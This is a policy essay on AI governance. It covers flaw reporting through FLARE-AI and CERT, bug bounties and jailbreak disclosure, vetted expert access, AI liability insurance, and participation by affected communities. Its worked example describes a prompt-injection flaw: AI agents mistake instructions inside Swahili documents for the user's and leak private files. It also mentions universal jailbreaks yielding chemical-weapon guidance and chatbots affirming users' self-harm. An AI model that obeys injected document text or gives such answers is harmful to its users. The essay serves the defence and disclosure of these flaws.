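In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of the reporting and routing, which they describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). Anyone can use it to describe a flaw in as few as six fields, or as many as 30 if they can supply more, and it then prepares one report for many recipients. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).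 Zhu and colleagues estimate that without it, a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms. At launch, however, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

Reports from FLARE-AI can go to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. Experts there will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The experts can also give a flaw a public identification number and publish a notice about it.

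### One flaw from discovery to repair

To see what the centre would add, suppose a linguist in Nairobi studies AI agents that read documents for their users. She finds that the agents are more likely to mistake a document's text for their user's instructions when the document is in Swahili. An attacker could exploit this to make an agent leak private files.

She tests the fault with invented files on her own accounts, 100 times for each product. One developer's agent fails 60 times and another's fails 35 times. She enters both results in a flaw report and leaves the working text out of anything she publishes.

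The centre's staff reproduce the fault and check for it in products she has not tested. They find that a third developer's agent also fails, and they identify a legal software company that runs the first developer's model in its own product. They alert all four companies on the same day and plan to publish in 60 days.

The first developer improves its filter within two weeks, and when the linguist repeats her test, the agent fails only twice. The second developer explains why it needs longer and gets three more weeks. The third finishes its fix before the deadline. The legal software company can't change the model, so it turns off document reading until it receives the first developer's fix. The centre then publishes a notice that credits the linguist, and she publishes her paper.

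If she had emailed only the first developer, it might have repaired its own agent and left the others exposed. Existing programmes might also have rejected part of her report. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time, so one that works 35% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker who can send a document to thousands of people does not need it to work every time.

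The centre's quick reply may be the hardest part to achieve. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and by August 2026 was getting roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called his project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same faults. FLARE-AI makes it easier to send reports, but somebody still has to read them, and if the centre had too few staff, reports would just wait there instead.

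### Which developers reward reports in 2026

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a fault. The table combines evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, information from the developers' own pages, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August.

| Developer | What outsiders can report | Top reward | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological dangers, and cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | $35,000 for biology, nothing for cyber | Jailbreaks in other areas |
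| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls, and biological jailbreaks in a separate programme | $25,000 for a biological jailbreak in GPT-5.5 | Most other jailbreaks |
| Google | Security and abuse faults in its AI products, including agents that take harmful actions | $20,000 | Jailbreaks and objectionable answers |
| Meta | Privacy and security faults, such as extracting training data | $30,000 | Jailbreaks and objectionable answers |
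| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Conventional security faults | About $20,000 | Model behaviour and AI safety |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public programme found | None | Everything |

The Future of Life Institute's summary credits Meta with offering bounties for catastrophic risks, but the detailed entry describes the programme as covering only privacy and security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that Meta excludes jailbreaks.

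Bounties work reasonably well for conventional security faults. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* (2026), relays a Wall Street Journal report that researchers from the start-up Hacktron AI gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code while taking part in OpenAI's bounty programme. They told the company, which fixed the vulnerabilities. Researchers who find a dangerous fault in a model's behaviour have fewer places to report it.

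The biological programmes also restrict what researchers may disclose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) admits participants by application and requires them to sign an NDA. They may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been resolved. OpenAI also requires an NDA for its biology programme, which it extended to GPT-5.6 in 2026. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it launched in March, though it may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these NDAs make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer about a jailbreak that affects both.

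Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure because Anthropic set up the channel after the American government restricted the model. The timing is consistent with their explanation, but biological jailbreaks may also be more dangerous to share, which could explain the difference too.

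Developers usually rate the severity of jailbreaks themselves. They have a reason to understate it, because admitting a universal jailbreak undermines claims about their safeguards. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which would let other people challenge a developer's rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals.

Without a proper channel, a report may get no useful answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. The security company Mindgard emailed the Chinese developer Moonshot AI on 27 July 2026 about flaws in two models and wrote again about a week later. Moonshot later opened an internal investigation, according to Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*.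 Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages replies, because evidence that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. They do not show that this is why xAI did not respond further.

### Does publishing flaws help attackers?

A published jailbreak helps anyone who wants to misuse the model, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. This is a good reason not to post working methods on social media, but a weak reason to keep them secret permanently. Attackers may find the same flaw on their own, a developer that faces no deadline can put off the repair, and customers who haven't been told about the flaw don't know to take precautions.

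Software companies and security researchers argued for years over how to disclose vulnerabilities before settling on coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, gives it a limited time to fix the problem, and then publishes. The wait protects users, and the deadline gives the company a reason to act. Anthropic follows this practice when it finds vulnerabilities in other people's software. It aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released. Its biology programme, by contrast, requires lifelong silence.

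AI flaws do not always fit this model. A programmer can often repair a software vulnerability by changing a few lines of code, but Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. But developers can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. And a jailbreak may produce information that remains dangerous after the developer fixes the model, such as instructions for making a weapon.

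Disclosure rules should therefore depend on the kind of flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which malicious people could soon exploit and developers can fix, from behavioural flaws that make a model less reliable or harm its users' wellbeing. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and gives developers advance notice of them. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that a model flatters its users or gives poor advice in Swahili, because attackers gain little from it and users who know about it can protect themselves.

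For dangerous jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. They also want statistics published on how many jailbreaks researchers find, how serious they are and how long fixes take. This would give the public most of what it needs to judge a developer without giving attackers a method. A disclosure deadline could also prompt developers to respond publicly to findings, which the Belfer Center study found they rarely do.

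### Sending safety information to vetted experts

Outsiders use flaw reports to tell developers what they have found. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers in turn share information with governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.

Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains and uses its models, because competitors could exploit the information. Governments, experts, and participating developers would all receive test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. In biology, for example, only governments would see which datasets went into a model, but experts would learn whether tests had shown that the model could help someone make a pathogen. The experts would advise governments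 and developers, and help governments decide what developers should report.

Kolt and colleagues set three requirements for these experts. They must be able to keep information highly secure. They need significant expertise in a relevant field, especially one where the government lacks it. They also need a "security mindset", meaning the ability and inclination to spot a system's weaknesses and ways to misuse it.

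A developer could remove its name from reports to experts and competitors, but not from reports to governments. This would protect its reputation and might encourage it to report more, but it would also make it harder for an academic to notice that one company keeps having the same accident. Kolt and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour too, but theirs would protect developers from liability arising from what they report, rather than protect researchers from developers.

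The security requirement favours well-known institutions. A large university can pay for secure computers and staff to manage them, while a freelance researcher or a small rights group probably can't. Whoever selects the experts may also treat a famous employer as proof of competence. Reputation and contacts already matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew inside companies to get attention for their findings, which most researchers can't do. Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many developers, says companies still dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs.

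Some vetting is unavoidable for information that could help someone build a weapon. The scheme would be fairer if the strictest requirements applied only to that information, and if researchers could qualify through good flaw reports as well as through their employer. A university could also let outside experts use its secure facilities. Without these measures, the scheme would mostly give information to people who already have ways to get it, and would leave out people with some of the language skills and professional backgrounds that make independent research valuable.

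### Researchers' own ties to industry

Academics who are independent of the company they study may still have links to the industry. Noam Kolt did his work on responsible reporting at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors were based there. Their paper lists independence among the qualities governments need to receive information. It also describes the outside experts as independent, but does not make independence a requirement for them. A professor who consults for one developer could therefore qualify to read confidential reports about its competitors.

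*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* has authors affiliated with organisations that have an interest in its proposals. These include Google and Microsoft, whose products outsiders would test, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty programmes and could gain business from new ones. Longpre and Appel list the affiliations openly, and the organisations' involvement may make the scheme more practical.

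University research centres also work with developers. At the 2024 workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad mentioned the company's collaboration with a Stanford centre on HELM, a system for comparing language models. The Future of Life Institute uses a safety benchmark from the same centre to help grade OpenAI and its competitors. There is no sign that the collaboration affected the scores, but readers comparing the grades should know about it.

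Bounties create a different conflict of interest from paid audits. Bounty hunters are paid for finding faults, so they have no reason to be lenient. But they may concentrate on the faults that pay, and an NDA can prevent them from telling anyone except the developer what they found. A researcher who accepts a bounty for a biological jailbreak may be unable to mention it in a paper on the same model.

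Researchers can deal with many of these conflicts by disclosing them. Each published test could state who paid for the computing, whether a developer reviewed the text, and whether the researcher consults for a developer, owns its shares or is applying for a job there. Vetted experts who see confidential reports need stricter rules because readers cannot check their work. These experts should not review reports about a company they have recently worked for or its close competitors.

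## Can insurers make frontier AI safer?

Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have a financial reason to make those customers safer. But insurance can make customers less careful, because people have less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers improve safety only if their efforts reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

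An insurer has four main ways to influence safety:

- It can charge careful customers a lower premium, for example if they monitor their AI agents well.
- It can refuse to cover a customer that lacks certain controls or hasn't passed an audit, and refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms.
- It can collect data on losses from all its customers and learn which precautions work.
- It can pay for experts after a loss, such as investigators who work out how an agent got into a network.

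Advocates of AI insurance often cite nineteenth-century steam boilers. In 1865, a boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. Koivula and Tlaie say a qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of German inspection body that now also certifies vehicles and medical devices. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has both inspected and insured boilers since 1866. Finding a cracked plate saved the insurer a claim and may have saved the lives of people working nearby.

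Boilers suited this arrangement well. One boiler was much like another, an inspector could see corrosion or test the pressure, and an explosion usually wrecked only one site. Frontier models change every few months, and evaluators have no equivalent of a pressure test for many of their dangers.

A closer precedent may be American workplace insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how, in the 1910s, employers became clearly liable for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline insurers caused. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that provides AI insurance, which he joined after doing the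 research.

### When would a developer pay for a safety control?

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A control that costs $3 million a year would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by $5 million a year. The table assumes that the insurer can check that the control works and that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. Real premiums are higher because they also cover the insurer's costs, profit and uncertainty.

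| | Insurer covers the full $1 billion | Cover stops at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Premium without the control | $10 million | $1 million |
| Premium with the control | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Saving on the premium | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of the control | $3 million | $3 million |
| Net effect on the developer | Gains $2 million | Loses $2.5 million |

A fully insured developer buys the safety control because it lowers the premium by more than the control costs. If cover stops at $100 million, the premium saving is far too small to justify the purchase.

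The table leaves out the $900 million above the limit, which the developer would have to pay itself. The control reduces the expected cost of that uninsured loss by $4.5 million, so a developer that expected to pay would buy the control with or without insurance. The incentive disappears if the developer would go bankrupt before paying, if courts would not hold it liable, or if its managers ignore an event with a 1% chance of happening this year.

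Insurance can therefore improve safety mainly where something weakens developers' own reasons to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds several such factors in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, competitors can copy safety research that others paid for, and start-up founders are often overconfident. He thinks bankruptcy is a lesser problem for the largest developers because they have large assets.

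Some disasters would bankrupt even those companies. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed what the company and its insurer could pay, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent the toll from reaching two million. Insurance also does little about losses for which a developer is not legally liable. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), make this point against the idea that insurance could work without liability.

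### What insurers cover in late 2026

Nobody sells as much cover as the largest developers want. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, the Wall Street Journal reported in autumn 2026 (the story also ran in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Testudo would like to fill the gap, but the developers describe the same problem. Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

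Developers have some insurance. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 and was considering using investors' money to pay larger claims, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Ordinary policies also cover many small losses, but Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions include some of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most.

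Businesses that use AI face a different problem, because many of their policies neither mention nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall into this "silent" category, Hindustan Times reports. Some insurers want to end the ambiguity. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

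By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes their use as limited. AIG, for example, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to do so yet, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they impose exclusions. So probably fewer businesses have lost cover than the number of filings suggests. Where exclusions apply, they may harm injured people as well as policyholders. For example, if a small pharmacy's software gives a patient the wrong dose, the pharmacy may be unable to pay her without insurance.

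Specialist insurers sell policies that name AI risks explicitly. AIUC combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely errors are before they agree to cover a system, which amounts to an audit. This is the boiler model applied to AI. Some of the policies are narrow, however. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The first limit might rule out coverage for an agent that exceeds its instructions. The second might rule out frontier models, because nobody can fully explain how they work.

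A policy can still reassure a developer's investors and regulators, because it shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to risk money on its assessment. But the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit and pays nothing for excluded events, so a $50 million policy implies little about the chance of a $1 billion disaster and nothing about the chance of an excluded one.

### Did cyber insurers improve security?

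Cyber insurance is the best available test of whether insurers can make a fast-changing technology safer. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the hope that insurers would use their claims data to find the best security measures and reward companies that adopted them.

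According to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, this did not happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Since insurers could not tell which customers were secure, most set premiums by revenue and industry. In the earlier example, an insurer that did this would charge the developer $10 million with or without the control, so even with full cover the developer would have no reason to buy the control.

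Insurers also struggled to predict losses. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Stricter checks would have helped, but an insurer that insists on them can lose customers to a less demanding competitor.

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have learned from these failures. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require a few controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for attacks. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls cyber insurance one of the few market forces that push organisations to adopt such controls. But RUSI says the overall effect on ransomware attacks is not yet known, and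 that poor data and low uptake mean insurance cannot replace regulation. Even the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, describes cyber insurance as a "still under-realised" means of governance.

Theoretical work is mixed too. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites several models in which insurance lowers the security of connected systems even though it saves each customer money. In a later model, insurance can improve security if customers perceive the risks in a particular way. The 65 professionals interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* were divided on whether insured victims are more likely to pay ransoms, which would encourage further attacks.

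The evidence suggests that insurers can spread a simple precaution once experts agree that it works and someone can cheaply check that customers use it. Multi-factor authentication meets both conditions, and some defences against hijacked AI agents may eventually meet them too. There is much less reason to expect insurers to discover how to prevent a loss of control over AI, because specialist evaluators don't yet know how to measure the danger.

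Cyber insurance also shows how paying for expert help after a loss can interfere with collecting data about it. Insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee an investigation, and Schwarcz and Wolff say these lawyers sometimes do not want the findings recorded or shared, because someone could use them in court. The insurer may therefore not know which safeguards its customer had in place when the attack happened. Withholding the findings reduces the customer's liability but makes it harder to learn how to prevent future attacks.

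Trout agrees that this is a problem and says only public policy can really fix it, through disclosure rules and clearer liability. Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory reporting of AI incidents before governments rely on insurers. The advocate and the sceptics largely agree, at least on reporting, and insurers would need the data anyway.

### Compulsory cover, industry mutuals and a state backstop

Trout's main proposal is to require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company, because a captive would not be independent enough to restrain the developer.

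He warns against a broader insurance requirement of perhaps $100 million that lets insurers exclude catastrophes. It would cover many businesses and many small accidents. Insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims. This would help compensate people for common mistakes but do little about disasters.

Evidence from environmental insurance supports the distinction. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have done little good or even increased harm, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Insurers put more effort into prevention when one claim could cause them a serious loss.

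A $2 billion requirement would exceed what insurers now offer. Trout expects cover to be unavailable at limits much above $500 million, so somebody would have to create a new insurer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a limit of a few hundred million dollars, which comes to $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover.

He would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Frontier developers would insure one another, set safety conditions together and share the cost of research. Each would have a reason to watch the others, because a careless member could cost them all money. If developers refused to form one, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly.

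American nuclear power has both arrangements. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual, and American Nuclear Insurers is a joint venture of insurance companies. The latter employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. Serious safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout partly credits insurers for the decline. But public regulators also inspect the plants, so the record does not show that insurers could achieve this alone.

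**No loss history.** Critics of all these proposals object that insurers cannot price a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout answers that insurers can test live AI systems cheaply, which they could never do with a reactor meltdown. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. However, Trout's review found that insurers failed badly at pricing dangers they had not imagined, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the pandemic. He suggests that insurers regularly rehearse possible disasters so that fewer surprise them. This may help, but new models keep gaining abilities, so last year's rehearsal may already be out of date.

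AI losses could also arrive all at once, because thousands of businesses may use the same model. Fire insurers can spread their risk because a fire in one town does not start fires in every other town. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, AI Central reports. Insurers fear a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims together. A mutual of a few developers would not spread the risk much either. If five equal members shared a $2 billion claim, each would pay $400 million, including the four that were not at fault. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for such disasters and bases his case on prevention instead.

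Losses from the largest catastrophes would exceed any insurer's capital. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at around $20 billion, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Some people in the industry therefore want the government to pay for losses above a certain amount. Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped offering it. Major building projects halted because lenders required this cover, and the government responded by providing subsidised insurance.

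A free backstop would make the moral hazard worse. Suppose the state promised to pay all losses above $100 million in the earlier example. The $3 million control would then save even a rich, fully liable developer only $0.5 million, and taxpayers would get most of the benefit. The state could reduce this problem by charging developers for the promise and attaching safety conditions, but it would then have to price the same risk that insurers could not. Cyber insurers have also asked for a backstop, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it is still unclear which losses the government would regard as catastrophic or what it would ask for in return.

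Of the objections, uncertain liability is the one lawmakers can do most about. An insurer cannot easily price a policy if nobody knows whether a developer must pay when a criminal misuses its model. Under the usual legal test, negligence, a developer pays only if it was careless by the standards of its industry. Trout says this might give a single insurer covering every developer a reason to oppose better safety practices, because they would raise the standard that courts expect of all its customers. He therefore favours making developers pay for certain catastrophes whether or not they were careless. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers would price the risk crudely even if liability were stricter, and want regulators to require audits and tests directly. Their approach seems the better starting point for catastrophic risks because it does not depend on an insurance market that doesn't exist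 yet.

### Insurers as evaluators, funders and responders

Most insurers would be poor evaluators of frontier models. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that many insurers have the technical staff, so insurers would probably hire the same few specialists that developers and governments already compete for. A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its member companies, as the nuclear industry does, but those engineers would be assessing either their own employer or its competitors.

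An insurer could be more useful for getting evaluators access. METR and similar groups depend on developers' goodwill, while an insurer can make access a condition of cover. The insurer has power over a start-up whose customers demand proof of insurance, but less over a developer that can pay claims itself, unless the law requires insurance.

Insurers could also fund audits. An auditor that the insurer chose and paid would not depend on the developer for its fee. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer large discounts to developers that undergo credible outside assessments. But an insurer would pay only for audits of risks it insures. If its policy capped coverage at $100 million and excluded biological weapons, it would have little reason to fund tests of that risk. It might also keep the results private, so the public would still need evaluators who can publish their findings.

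Insurers and evaluators already have personal ties. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, was on METR's board when he co-wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Trout and Kvist. His experience in both fields may be valuable, but METR would have to manage the conflict of interest if AIUC started buying evaluations or insuring developers that METR assesses.

Insurers can provide money and people quickly after an incident. In the United States, private insurers are part of the government's emergency plan for nuclear accidents and keep staff ready to give victims immediate financial help. An AI insurer could keep forensic experts on call and pay for a hospital to restore its systems before anyone has determined who was at fault. But insurers have a conflict of interest in investigating the cause, because the amount they owe may depend on the findings. Air accident investigators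 exclude insurers from their inquiries for that reason.

Insurers' conditions can discourage people from reporting problems. David Sacks, a member of the White House's new AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability after someone had reported a safety issue internally. Executives might then fix reported problems sooner, or they might make it harder for staff to put problems in writing. An insurer that wants to hear about near misses would do better to promise not to penalise prompt reports.

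The operator of a damaged system may have its own insurer, whose interests differ from those of the developer's insurer. After paying the operator, the operator's insurer may try to recover the money from the developer, so it has a reason to look for evidence that the developer's agent caused the damage. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved in an attack. To find out, they would often need activity records that only the developer holds.

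## What should civil society organisations and affected communities do?

A patient who suspects that an AI agent caused her injury is unlikely to get the developer's records on her own. A civil society organisation might find her a lawyer, question the developer in public or press for a law that opens such records. But the organisation chose to work on AI and can stop when its money or interest runs out, while the patient's community bears the harm whether or not anyone speaks for it.

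Some civil society organisations test systems, as the Algorithmic Justice League did with face recognition. Others score companies' safety practices, as the Future of Life Institute does, or help people seek compensation. Many campaign, including the signatories of a September 2026 call to halt frontier AI, reported in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. These activities can conflict. A family suing a developer may want to accept a confidential settlement, while a campaigner wants to publish the evidence. A group that calls on a developer to stop work is also unlikely to get early access to that developer's next model.

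Organisations also differ in whom they can claim to represent. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, parents' groups, religious bodies and AI safety groups such as ControlAI. A teachers' union answers to its members, so it has some authority to say what they would accept in schools. ControlAI's arguments may be just as good, but teachers did not choose it to speak for them.

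### Who counts as affected?

Indian land law shows how consent can work when officials know who will bear a harm. Jauhar and colleagues explain that the state needs consent from 80% of affected families before it acquires land for a private company to use for a public purpose. The authorities must also work with those families to study the social impact. Officials can list the families because they know which land the project needs.

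Nobody could draw up such a list for every danger from a frontier model. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the affected community would be the whole public, and no campaign group could claim to represent it. Legislatures or randomly selected panels of citizens are better placed to decide how much of that risk to accept. Other harms fall more heavily on particular people, and developers can identify many of those people.

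Users are the easiest affected people to find because they have accounts. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A user or a relative may be able to describe how conversations changed over several weeks, which a test of single questions would miss. Developers could ask these people what to test without showing them anything confidential.

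Workers may use AI, work alongside it or lose their jobs to it. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reports that the call's signatories count the loss of entry-level jobs among the harms AI is already causing. Safety evaluators can do little about job losses, since a model may replace workers because it works well. But workers can tell evaluators how people use a system in practice, for example that staff approve an agent's suggestions without reading them when a queue builds up. Unions could collect such reports and protect the people who make them.

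Frontier models reach people in countries with no frontier developer, but those people can't vote for the politicians who regulate the developers. In September 2026, experts at a conference beside the UN General Assembly cited security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system as one of the summer's warnings about losing control of AI. El Cronista's *UN* reports that independent researchers, not the technology companies, discovered the breaches. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, want a more inclusive global dialogue and point out that AI data centres are depleting water reserves in drought-affected regions. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, complained that September that humanity was relying almost entirely on a few companies to make the right choices, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

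People harmed by an AI system need to know what happened and who will put it right, and they shouldn't have to join an advisory panel to find out. Their evidence may also help investigators, and they can tell them whether a proposed fix deals with what went wrong. But the one failure they know well may not be typical.

### Why they should take part

Affected people may know about harms that experts miss. Jauhar and colleagues compare them to residents in Japanese town planning, whom planners treat as experts on their own neighbourhoods. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may not need technical or legal knowledge to recognise that a system is harming them, though they often need both to get redress.

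AI developers seem to need help finding risks they haven't anticipated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies concentrated on categories they had chosen beforehand, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. These findings don't prove that communities would find the risks the companies miss.

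The second argument is that fairness requires giving people who bear a risk a say in how large it may be, even if they have no special knowledge. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". She replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. Altman may be right that some harm is worth accepting, since every useful technology causes some, but many of the people who would be harmed have no say in the decision.

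Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could catch up. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These answers suggest the public wants more caution than it is getting. But they don't measure how much risk people would accept from a particular model, or whether people would give up a useful medical tool to avoid that risk.

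Outsiders can also press for action, and campaign groups, unlike most evaluators, have no access to lose by complaining loudly. But public pressure often fails. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* reports that in September 2025 the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines, backed by more than 200 prominent figures, which urged governments to agree binding international limits by 2026. A year later, the moratorium's signatories complained that governments were still discussing future regulation.

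### What could go wrong

Most members of the public cannot judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, or whether a piece of malicious code is new. If they designed or ran the tests, they might miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Some organisations employ specialists who could do this work, and those specialists should have to meet the same standard as any other evaluator.

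A panel deciding on biological risk might want to see evidence that could help an attacker, but it usually wouldn't need the dangerous details. Specialists could tell the panel that novices using the model completed most of a difficult procedure, and leave the procedure unnamed. The panel would have to trust that summary, and a criminal might still learn from it which model to try.

Spokespeople may not be representative either. Organisations with offices near a capital, staff who speak English and donors interested in AI can attend meetings more easily than a village health worker can. Random selection reduces this bias but can leave out small groups. A randomly selected panel of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. A panel on medical agents would therefore need both randomly selected members and places reserved for the patients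 most at risk.

Developers can also consult people and then ignore them, which puts participants in the middle of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation at best. Volunteers lose time, and the developer can claim it listened. Even an organiser who wants to involve people properly may be unable to. De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch city that was supposed to include citizens and civil society groups in its human rights assessment but lacked the resources to do so.

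Short deadlines make it harder for the public to influence audits. In early December 2026, a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A large developer can find an auditor in four weeks, but that isn't enough time to seriously ask the public what the auditor should look for. One modest remedy would be to let companies hire auditors quickly but require them to publish the scope of the audit, invite comments and explain in writing which suggestions they rejected.

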